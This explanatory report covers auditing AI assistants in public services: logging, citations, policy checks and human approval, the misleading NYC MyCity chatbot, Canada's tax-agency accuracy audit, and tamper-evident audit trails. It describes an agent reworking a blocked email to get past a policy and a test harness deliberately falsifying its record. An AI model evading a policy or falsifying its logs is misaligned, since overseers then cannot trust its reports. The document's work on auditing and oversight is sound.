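# Auditing AI assistants in public services: logged steps and answers that are policy-checked or human-approved

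## How an AI assistant in a public service produces and records an answer

Governments use AI assistants to answer questions about tax, benefits and business rules, to draft decisions for officials and, in some places, to issue documents. These assistants are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on a great deal of text and produce an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, so a public body that runs an assistant needs to be able to trace how the assistant produced a given answer.

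Auditing an AI assistant means establishing afterwards what it did and whether it followed the rules. This depends on auditability, which means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to do so. Most of that evidence is in a log, the stored and time-stamped record of the steps that led to an answer or action. Some public bodies also run an automated check on the draft or require a person to approve it before it reaches the public. If the log is poor, nobody can tell afterwards whether the check or the approval had any effect.

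### From the question to the reply

In an invented example, a woman who works 16 hours a week asks a government website whether she can claim a housing supplement. The supplement goes to people who work fewer than 18 hours a week and have savings below a set amount. Until 31 March, claimants had to work fewer than 16 hours, so the right answer for her in March was no.

Software first screens the question. A filter may look for abuse, attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, personal details the service does not want to hold, and subjects the service does not cover. If the question fails, the software sends the user a stock refusal and does not pass the question to the LLM.

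The system then searches a fixed set of official documents for passages to base the answer on, a step called retrieval. It turns her question into a search query, often rewording it, then scores passages by how well they match and keeps the top few. The search usually runs on an index, a prepared copy of the documents, so it may still return the old version of a page that an official corrected this morning.

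The LLM then writes a draft based on the agency's standing instructions, the question, any earlier conversation and the retrieved passages. If the passages include the 18-hour rule, it will probably write that she can claim as long as her savings are low enough. But the model can depart from the passages, and most systems choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same input can produce a different draft another time.

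Some assistants can also call other software while drafting. A calculator might work out the weekly amount. If she has logged in, a lookup might fetch the hours her employer reported. The model writes the request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the bundle.

The draft may then have to pass an answer check, an automated test that developers often call a guardrail, before the user sees anything. The check can be a list of forbidden content, a second LLM that compares the draft with the passages, or a program that applies coded rules. A draft that fails is rewritten or replaced with a stock message. In some services, a member of staff also reads the draft before the user sees the reply. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a June 2026 government standard for systems that act with some autonomy, calls for guardrails on inputs, tools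 and outputs.

### What the log can hold

Each of these steps can leave a record, and each missing field closes off a particular line of inquiry.

| Step | Fields to log | What a reviewer cannot establish without them |
|---|---|---|
| Question and screening | Exact wording, time, conversation identifier, screening result | Whether she mentioned her hours or savings at all |
| Retrieval | Search query, passages returned, version of each passage | Whether the model had the 16-hour or the 18-hour rule to work from |
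| Drafting | Model version, standing instructions, settings, draft text | Whether a new model or a change of instructions altered the answer |
| Calls to other software | Tool name, values sent, result returned | Whether the fault lay in the hours on file or in the model's use of them |
| Answer check | Version of the check, result, reason for any failure, rejected drafts | Whether the answer passed at once or after several attempts |
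| Human approval | Approver, time, changes made | Who took responsibility, and what they altered |
| Release | Final text as shown, with its links, and time | What she actually read |

Off-the-shelf logging leaves many of these fields empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft set of shared field names for software that calls LLMs, includes fields for the model requested, the model that responded, and the amount of text going in and out. But by default, instructions, user messages and model outputs are not recorded, because such text is sensitive and bulky. An agency that kept the default would know which model was called, when, and roughly how long the answer was, but would have no record of the question or the answer itself. For live services where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own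 access controls, with a reference in the log. That seems sensible for benefits questions, which may well contain details about health or family.

Retrieved passages should be recorded more carefully than the conventions require. An agency has to turn this recording on, and even then the minimum is a document identifier and a relevance score. The identifier points to a page that may later change. If the guidance team overwrote the page on 1 April, a reviewer who opens it in June sees "18 hours" and cannot tell what the assistant retrieved in March. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose versioning prompts, retrieval indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, so that every change has a date and an author. The log of a single answer then only has to point to the versions in force at the time.

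Running the question again is a weak substitute for keeping the text, because the supplier may have replaced the model. Even with the same model, fixing the "seed", the setting that controls randomness, only makes the same result more likely.

Rejected drafts are easy to overlook because nobody outside the agency sees them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the assistant complied from the start or reworked the email to get past the policy. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design that also logs refusals. A supervising program accepts or refuses each proposal from the agents under it,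 and each decision produces exactly one log entry. The entry for a refusal includes the rule that the proposal would have broken, and all entries stay in the log permanently.

Official guidance does not yet settle which fields an agency must keep. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Enable AI auditing* makes end-to-end auditability mandatory for Australian agencies, but its examples of properly configured logging include "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs. The agency's addendum recommends capturing whatever prompts, inputs and outputs record keeping requires, across the whole workflow. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, was still unfinished in June 2026. The draft summarised in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention as triggers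 for logging, but it imposes no fixed schema.

A system may also capture a field without keeping it. The US National Archives and Records Administration takes the view, in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. The material's status depends on whether the agency later relied on it, circulated it or built it into its systems. Agencies may delete some records that exist only to help create another record as soon as that other record exists. An agency could reasonably read that as permission to delete a draft letter once the final letter is out, which would also delete the evidence of what the official changed.

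### Three kinds of explanation

Even a complete log gives only a sequence of events. Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail can show that one event followed another without showing that the first caused the second. To explain an answer to the person who received it, an agency can point to the sources the answer cites, to the rule applied step by step, or to the model's stated reasoning. These are different kinds of explanation, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

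A citation lets the reader check the answer by following the link and finding the 18-hour rule that supports it. That may be enough for her, but it is not enough for an auditor, because a correct citation can still be unfaithful, meaning that the cited passage played no part in producing the answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains how this happens: a model can write an answer from what it absorbed in training, then attach a retrieved passage that fits. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the assumption that cited documents really influenced the text critical and unverified. Some direct evidence against that assumption comes from van Dort and Heuss, who, according to *Cited but Unused* (2026), examined the inner workings of one fairly small model and found that shallow shortcuts drove its citations, in a process that ran alongside the writing of the answer.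 This is weak evidence about the larger models an agency might use, but if the same thing happens in them, correcting the guidance page may leave the wrong answer in place, because the answer never came from that page.

A rule trace records how software tests coded criteria one at a time. For example, an applicant who works 16 hours meets a criterion of fewer than 18. If she gave no figure for her savings, the savings criterion can't be tested, so the outcome stays open and the assistant should ask. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how LLMs evaluate rules with exceptions, describes a system that returns each outcome with the criteria behind it, and each criterion with a document identifier, a section reference and a direct quotation from the law. The software reaches its outcome by running these steps, so the trace records what it actually did.

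The weak points are earlier in the process, in the coding of the rules and the facts supplied to them. *Confidently Wrong* describes a system in which an LLM drafts the coded rules from the legislation and cites the clause for each. If a citation is missing or invalid, a verifier uses the passage closest in meaning instead, so some links between the rules and the law may be educated guesses. A trace can therefore accurately record how a rule was applied even if the LLM misread the statute when drafting that rule.

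A model's stated reasoning is the easiest explanation to obtain but the least reliable. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests prompting the model to think step by step and recording the result as one way to document an assistant's reasoning. But this text comes from the same process as the answer, and *Confidently Wrong* cautions that it may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. It is still worth keeping because it can show reviewers what to check. If it mentions a 16-hour limit, for example, a reviewer has good reason to suspect that the assistant used old guidance and can check the retrieved passages to confirm it. A numbered list of legal criteria written by an LLM is also stated reasoning, even if it looks like a rule trace.

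### Two conditions on the final answer

An agency can require policy conformance before an answer goes out, which means the answer must follow the written rules that govern it, whether law, official guidance, or rules of conduct for the assistant. It can also require human confirmation, which means a named person must approve a draft before it reaches the public or takes effect. Some services use both, and either requirement can be strict or nominal.

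Policy conformance is strict when a check tests the draft against the relevant rule and the release software blocks any draft that fails. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends building safeguards into the decision logic so that an assistant cannot bypass approvals. Conformance is nominal when the model has standing instructions to follow the guidance but nothing tests whether it did, or when a failed check raises a flag on a dashboard but the answer is still sent. A check can also be strict about the wrong thing, as when it blocks rude language every time but passes an answer that gives an out-of-date hours limit.

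Human confirmation is strict when the approver can see the question and the passages as well as the draft, has time to read them, and can refuse. An official who clears a long queue by pressing a button adds little more than a name to the log. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, makes real approval more like this over time. The approval field looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer also needs a record of the time spent and the edits made. Ojewale and colleagues make a similar point with an invented hospital, whose investigators would want to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. A low rate of editing is ambiguous, though, because the drafts may have been good.

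In a looser arrangement, which the Digital Transformation Agency calls a human-on-the-loop model, the system runs by itself while people observe and step in when needed. They oversee the system but do not approve individual answers.

Neither a policy check nor human approval guarantees a correct answer. A draft can agree with guidance that is out of date, and a conscientious official can misread a rule. The residual error is the share of answers or decisions that are still wrong after every check. Someone has to measure it by comparing a sample of released answers with the law, since it can't be worked out from the number of passes and approvals.

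### Why the duty is heavier for a public body

The woman in the example can't switch providers, as a bank customer could after bad advice from a chatbot, because only one agency pays the housing supplement. She does have the right to challenge a decision and to know the grounds for it. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints body, states that people must be able to dispute any administrative decision that an automated system made or helped to make. An administrative decision is a determination by a public body that changes someone's rights, duties or payments.

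According to the guide, an agency should be able to explain in non-technical terms who made the decision, under what authority and how. A statement of reasons would typically give the findings of fact, the legal authority, why the decision was preferable to the alternatives, and the routes of appeal. A printout of the outcome is not enough. Officials may edit the statement to make it readable, but users of the system must not be able to alter the audit trail behind it. Systems also need to keep old versions of the rules, because agencies sometimes decide backdated claims. If she applies in May for a payment covering March, the agency should use the 16-hour rule.

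Much of this advice assumes software that runs on explicit business rules, which can produce an audit trail almost automatically. An LLM has no such list of rules, so an agency that uses one has to assemble the audit trail from the logged passages, drafts, checks and approvals. This is one reason the missing fields matter more for a public agency than for a shop.

The agency's obligations to her also depend on what the assistant produced. *Automated decision making* (2025), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, lists uses ranging from commentary on law or policy, to summaries and recommendations for a decision-maker, to making the decision. For an assistant, it helps to distinguish between giving information, drafting a decision and carrying out an action.

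When the assistant tells the user that people who work fewer than 18 hours can claim, it is giving information, which changes nothing in her file. If it wrongly tells her that she does not qualify, she may never apply, leaving no refusal to appeal and no case file to reopen. The log may then be the only evidence that the agency misled her.

For a drafted decision, the assistant writes a letter granting or refusing the supplement, and an official signs it. The applicant can appeal, and a tribunal may want to know whose judgement it is reviewing. The record therefore has to keep the draft separate from the signed letter and show what the official changed.

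When the assistant executes an action, such as registering a claim, stopping a payment or issuing a certificate, the action takes effect without a further step. The values the assistant sends to other software and the result it receives then matter as much as any text. Undoing a mistake may mean recovering money or withdrawing a document that someone has already used. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies provide for human intervention where an action is irreversible or high-risk.

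## Outside tests of official answers in New York and Canada

Usually only the agency can read an assistant's log, but anyone else can ask the assistant questions and compare its replies with the law. Journalists did this with a New York City chatbot in 2024, and Canada's federal auditors did it in 2025 with the tax agency's telephone staff and chatbot. Both found far more errors than officials had led the public to expect.

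### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help people start and run businesses. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on how to avoid violations and fines. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, said "That can't happen to government" after recalling that an Air Canada chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds.

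Later that month The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, published the results of its own questions. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* gives these examples, among others:

| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | An employer can take workers' tips | Employers can't, though they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Cash | A restaurant can refuse cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |
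| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who use them | Refusing them is illegal, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Funeral prices | A funeral business can conceal its prices | The Federal Trade Commission forbids this |

An owner who followed the answers to these ordinary questions would have broken the law. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that there were no limits on residential rents. The Markup found similar errors when its reporters asked in other languages.

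The chatbot's answers also varied. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz, a business news site, asked about rental assistance and got the right answer. Someone who tests an LLM by asking each question once can easily miss an error. If an assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, and each reply is independent, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error. A tester who asks ten times has a 35% chance of missing it.

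Outside testing also can't show how many people an error reached. The Markup could not tell whether anyone had acted on the false information. The city could have searched its conversations for questions about tips or vouchers, but its stated policy was to review questions to improve the answers and otherwise delete the data within 30 days. If it followed that policy, most conversations from the first four months had been deleted by the time the story appeared.

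### A relevant link under a wrong answer

According to Quartz, the chatbot answered "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips" and cited the city's Payroll and Tip Reporting information, a sensible official source for a question about tips. But the answer was wrong, because New York's Department of Labor prohibits employers from taking any part of an employee's tip.

This could have happened in at least three ways. The retrieved passage may have covered only how to report tips, and the model may have filled the gap with a guess. The passage may have contained the correct rule and the model misread it, perhaps by confusing an employer's right to count tips towards the minimum wage with a right to keep them. Or the model may have attached the link after writing the answer. The remedies would be, respectively, to add a page to the index, to change the model or its instructions, and to stop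 treating the link as evidence of the answer's source. The retrieved passages would help to narrow down the cause, but a journalist has only a screenshot of the answer.

A citation does not make an answer conform to policy. The chatbot's answer would have passed if the city had checked only for a link to an official page. An automated check before release, such as the one in Britain's GOV.UK Chat, has to compare the answer's claims with what the rule allows. The MyCity page left that comparison to users by suggesting that they verify answers through the links provided, but The Markup found that the chatbot often gave no links.

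### The city's response

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said he had given the whole story to the team to fix. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, the city changed the notice on the page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and tell users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The notice did not affect the answers. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes.

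The day after Adams's press conference, the Associated Press asked the chatbot its own questions. In *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, Offenhartz (2024) reported that the chatbot wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said a restaurant could still serve cheese with rat bites if it assessed the damage and informed the customers.

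Adams argued that new technology improves when users find its problems: "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible". Public use did expose errors that the city's own preparation had missed, but a shop owner could be fined for following the city's wrong advice, and a city that deletes the conversations can't warn the people it misinformed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who later co-wrote the paper on audit trails with Ojewale and colleagues, said that a city that replaces a person with a chatbot loses accountability "while not getting anything in return".

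The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that by early 2026 visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, and that its page carried the instruction "ask an NYC government question only." Refusing more questions reduces wrong answers but makes the service less useful. Improvement was also hard to judge from outside because the team could fix the answers to the published questions one by one. A fair retest needs new questions about the same rules.

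Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down and posted a message saying the beta test had ended.

### America.gov

The US federal government launched a much larger service, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It answers questions about federal services and benefits and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the site promises every answer comes from official government websites "with links to the original sources", and that the White House promises "an up-to-date answer" to any question. Given the tips case in New York, the links are useful but don't guarantee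 that an answer is right. Scribner advises users to check important information against the cited pages.

America.gov refuses some requests for financial, tax or legal advice, but the boundary is unclear. When Axios tried one of the site's own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, it got a disclaimer that the chatbot could not give investment, tax or legal advice, followed by a description of several options. The chatbot also began declining some political questions after launch. Outsiders can detect such a change only if they asked the same question earlier.

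America.gov users don't need an account, and the White House says the site aims to preserve personal privacy, but Scribner's account of the launch gives no retention period for stored conversations, whereas MyCity published one. Retention will matter more once the site handles forms, applications and renewals, which is promised by early 2027. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that President Trump has signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

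### What Canada's auditors heard on the phone

The Markup chose its questions to find faults, so its results don't give an error rate. Measuring one requires a planned set of questions and a fixed way to mark the answers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) comes closer to this, though most of it concerns human staff rather than AI. Between February and May 2025, auditors placed 167 calls to the tax agency's contact centres and asked general questions about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. None of the questions required access to a taxpayer's file.

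Staff answered the individual tax questions accurately only 17% of the time, and the questions on benefits and business taxes just over half the time. The auditors marked completeness separately, and only about a third of the answers on benefits and business taxes were complete.

The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each area. These included account-specific questions, where staff open the caller's file to address, for example, an error code or the status of a benefit application.

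| Area | Test calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, account-specific questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Staff did much better on individual taxes and benefits when they had a file to look at, but not on business taxes. The kinds of questions asked probably explain part of the difference. About 45% of the account-specific ones concerned problems with the agency's online portal, and looking up a status on a screen is easier than working out whether someone qualifies for a deduction.

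The figures for general questions in the recordings are uncertain. Only about one call in five is general, so each percentage probably rests on around ten calls. The test calls are more reliable but also have limits. In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, a reply published in November 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency pointed out that only 50 of the 167 calls concerned individual taxes. If those 50 were a simple random sample, the true accuracy would probably be between 9% and 30%. However, the auditors used at most five questions, and different questions might have produced better or worse results. Even so, the sample's limits are unlikely to account for the gap between 17% accuracy and a good result.

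### How the agency arrived at 94%

The agency had been reporting a very different accuracy figure of 94%, based on its quality programme's review of more than 130,000 calls in the 2024–25 financial year. Evaluators listen to complete recordings and mark them against a standard checklist, and team leaders do not assess their own teams, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026).

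Part of the gap comes from the mix of calls. The agency scores answers to whatever callers ask, and about 80% of calls are account-specific, while the auditors' test calls were all general. But the mix can't explain the whole gap. If staff answered every account-specific question correctly and 17% of the general ones, overall accuracy would be about 83%. Even if they got 56% of the general questions right, the best result in the test calls, overall accuracy would be at most about 91%.

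The agency was also inconsistent about what the 94% covered. Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, describes 94% as the accuracy of account-specific calls in one place and as the result of all the reviews in another. The prepared opening remarks add that the Auditor General had confirmed the account-specific figure. That is fair for individual taxes and benefits, but the auditors found only 71% accuracy for business taxes.

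The two measures also differ in how strictly answers are marked. The auditors re-marked 51 of the agency's evaluations. In business taxes, the agency had rated every call accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate, but found only 50% complete. One evaluator had passed a call as accurate after assessing a single response, although the other responses in the call were wrong. Basing a percentage on 130,000 reviews rather than 50 test calls does not correct for lenient marking.

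When evaluators found an error, the agency used the finding to score the employee, but the auditors saw no sign that anyone had contacted the caller to correct it. The agency had a recording, a finding and presumably a way to reach the caller, which is more than New York had for its chatbot users.

The agency defended its staff by saying that general questions often depend on a caller's circumstances and are harder to answer precisely. This defense has some merit, but staff can ask about those circumstances, and Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights entitles callers to complete and accurate information.

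### Staff answers as a benchmark for AI

These results show a problem with the common practice of judging AI assistants by comparing their answers with those of experienced staff. If the agency had tested a chatbot on the auditors' individual tax questions by measuring how often it agreed with phone staff, a chatbot that got everything right would have scored about 17%, much lower than one that repeated the staff's mistakes. The reference answers have to come from the law and current guidance, and someone with time to look things up has to check them.

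Human confirmation has a similar problem, because an official who would give the wrong answer on the phone may well approve the same wrong answer in a draft. Reading a draft with the relevant passages attached is probably easier than answering a live caller, so the 17% can't be used directly as an estimate of bad approvals. The evidence on incentives applies more readily to approvers. Completeness and accuracy together made up 9% of a contact centre employee's performance score, while call handling time and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. An agency that scored its approvers this way could expect them to approve quickly.

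### Charlie before and after the upgrade

The auditors also put six questions, two from each area, to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which answered two correctly. Other AI tools freely available on the web, which the audit does not name, answered five correctly. Six questions are far too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and the gap of three could partly be luck. The result still embarrassed the agency, because the general tools had no special access to its material.

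Auditor General Karen Hogan said in a parliamentary hearing, transcribed on openparliament.ca, that Charlie had a hard time with business questions because it held only general information about personal income tax. A better language model would not fill that gap in the source documents. The gap is also a reason to have the chatbot say when it doesn't cover a subject.

It is less clear which version of Charlie the auditors tested. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), a Canadian Press story, describes it as rule-based, meaning it did not generate new text. But according to the agency's briefing notes, a generative test version gave more than 1.5 million answers between April and August 2025. The audit gives no date for the six questions, so both versions may have been in use at the time. A record of which version gave each answer would have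 shown which one the auditors tested.

In November 2025 the agency expanded the generative version's coverage from about 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, adding material for businesses. Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reported that this version was about 90% accurate in tests before release. The tool's measured accuracy had at one point been 70%. The 90% figure comes from the agency itself, and the auditors' experience with its call reviews is a reason to check the test questions and how the answers were marked.

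The chatbot's accuracy in live use is unknown. The agency told Parliament that it could not determine precisely how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing all the transcripts. An exact count would require that, but an estimate from a random sample would be enough. If reviewers marked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% correct, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The agency already marks more than 100,000 phone calls a year, so it has the capacity to do this.

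AI Answers, a separate federal service that covers the government's whole website, has newer figures. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reported 94% accuracy in its first trial in summer 2025, 95% in the second, and 96.7% in the third, which ran until January 2026 and involved 3,222 questions. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) described an expert evaluation of 800 trial questions, carried out with government departments. In its breakdown by department, 22% of questions concerned the tax agency. Because experts evaluated real users' questions, the figures deserve more weight than a demonstration would. But they come from the government that built the service, and accuracy on tax questions may be lower than the average across all subjects.

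### When a taxpayer relies on a wrong answer

On its current chatbot page, the agency warns that answers may not be fully accurate and tells people to use them "at your own risk". Charlie only gives information, so it appears to fall outside Canada's directive on automated decisions. A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer when filing a return may still owe penalties and interest.

The agency can cancel these when its own incorrect information caused the problem, according to its briefing notes, but it decides case by case. Tax lawyer David Rotfleisch told the radio station CJME that people who file incorrectly after bad advice from a call centre have no legal recourse. Both statements can be true because the relief is discretionary.

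A taxpayer who asks for that relief will want to show what the agency told them, and how easily they can do so depends on whether they asked by telephone, in a chat with staff or through the chatbot. The agency records telephone calls for its quality reviews. According to Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, it also stores transcripts of online chats with staff. For the chatbot, the same page states both that chat history is "not stored or used" and that the agency temporarily retains questions and other interactions to improve the user's experience. If a person relied on the chatbot in March and receives a penalty notice in the autumn, the agency may no longer have the answer, and they may have no record of it unless they saved a copy.

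## What a record must contain to settle a dispute about an assistant

A taxpayer who saved a copy of a chatbot's answer can prove what it told them, but proving that an agency broke its own rules takes more evidence. Suppose the benefits office in the housing supplement example sends the woman a letter refusing her claim. She complains that no officer looked at it, and the office replies that an officer approves every letter. To settle this, someone has to find the letter, work out how it was produced, compare that with the rule on approvals, identify who was responsible, and have grounds for trusting the records.

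Nian and colleagues turn these tasks into a framework for auditing AI agents, which are AI systems that can act by calling other software, such as an assistant that drafts and posts letters. They express an audit's result as a five-part verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each part depends on a condition that the record must meet.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | In the dispute over the letter | Measures |
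|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | The log holds the letter's text, recipient and time | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | The log also holds rejected drafts, retries and approvals | Share of phases in the log; amount of work in the missing ones |
| ν, comply or violate | Policy checkability | The log has every field that the rule on approvals refers to | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay before a breach can come to light |
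| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | The log links the letter to the software that sent it and to the people behind it | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain |
| σ, the protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Nobody could have changed the log unnoticed | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

A log can do well on one measure of a condition and badly on the other. If an office logs all 100 letters it sends but keeps only two of the eight fields needed to reconstruct each one, it has recorded 100% of its actions but only 25% of the necessary detail. Similarly, a log that covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

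Gaps in the log are also hard to interpret. If it has no entry for a second review, either nobody did the review or nobody logged it. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open, though they suggest that logging the start and end of each phase might resolve it.

Under their definition, a system is auditable if it reaches a minimum score on each condition. They give no guidance on setting those minimums and have not yet completely audited a deployed system. The framework is therefore more useful as a list of things to ask for than as a test a service can pass.

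### How one missing field can block a whole class of checks

Suppose an office requires every refusal to be approved by an officer who did not handle the original claim, but its log stores only the time of each approval and not the officer's name. A refusal with no approval clearly breaks the rule, but for any approved refusal, the log can't show whether the approving officer had also handled the claim.

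Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide whether an action followed a rule. If a field in F is missing from every entry that could help, the outcome is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". This follows directly from the definition of F, and they concede that it is "not a deep result", but it means an agency should list its rules before it designs its log. If six of an office's 20 rules depend on the approver's name and the log omits it, auditors can use the log to settle disputes about only the other 14, however many events it holds.

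Later analysis can't restore a field that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues tested a partial substitute for missing logs. Their method slightly biases an AI agent's word choice so that an auditor with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. With all agent identifiers removed, attribution fell to between 22% and 24%. Even a perfect version would identify only the software that wrote a letter and wouldn't show which officer approved it.

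### Hash chains and the four levels of integrity

The office also has to show that nobody edited the log after the complaint arrived. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code that serves as a fingerprint: the same text always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code of the entry before it:

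hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. This invented log uses four-character codes, but real codes are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10, assistant drafts letter 88 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14, officer 14 approves letter 88 | 7c1e | b03a |
| 3 | 09:40, letter 88 goes to the mail contractor | b03a | 52f9 |

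If someone later changes "officer 14" to "officer 22", an auditor who recalculates the code for entry 2 will get something other than b03a and can tell that the log was edited. But someone who controls the whole log can also recalculate the codes for entries 2 and 3 so that everything matches again. The last code will then differ from 52f9, but an auditor can notice this only if someone outside the office kept a copy of the original code.

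Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no code ties them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

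A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It protects the log only after the log is signed. If the office signs its March log in June, the signature doesn't show that the log stayed unchanged in April and May. And if the assistant's software holds the key, that software can sign false entries too.

### Why an intact chain can be incomplete

If someone deletes entry 3 from the invented log, entries 1 and 2 still match and form a shorter chain. Shaw (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *No Decision Without a Record*. The tested system decides whether an AI agent may make a particular call to other software, and it stores each decision in a hash chain. Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions that the client had received vanished from the log, yet every chain still verified.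 Shaw could count the losses only because the client had kept its own list of the answers it received.

In the normal setting, the system saves each decision before answering and does not answer if the save fails. Shaw tested this over 70 runs, nearly all of them with a fault such as a crash, a frozen database or a full disk. The log contained all 125,112 decisions that reached the client.

Even so, the log recorded decisions, not actions. It included 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline, when the client would normally have stopped waiting. Similarly, in the benefits office, an entry clearing a letter for posting would not prove that the letter was sent.

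Some events never enter the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI coding agents, whose records come from the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes messages to and from the model. They made one harness falsify its own record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs because the entries were already false when the chain sealed them.

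Records can also have gaps without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one part of the study, 19 of its 28 runs had such gaps. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Reading the record more carefully does not help much. When 20 people read 115 altered records, with three readers for each, a majority of the three flagged only 37% of them, along with 10% of the unaltered originals. The AI model with the fewest false alarms caught 49% of the altered records.

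A second record, which the harness did not write, worked far better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the processes the harness started, in a ledger that the harness could not change. A program then compared the two records, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission by the harness and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or alteration. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

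The model's supplier had its own copies of all 708 calls in that test, and they matched the ledger exactly. A public body might also be able to use records held by its model supplier or mail contractor, though a supplier's copy of benefits questions is one more store of personal data to protect. The catch rates come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes and may not hold for letters, but a reader checking a record of letters would still need a second account to compare it with.

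### What checking and logging cost

Nian and colleagues respond to the objection that all this is too slow by testing Aegis, a program that sits between an AI agent and the software it calls. Aegis checks each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained entry for each decision.

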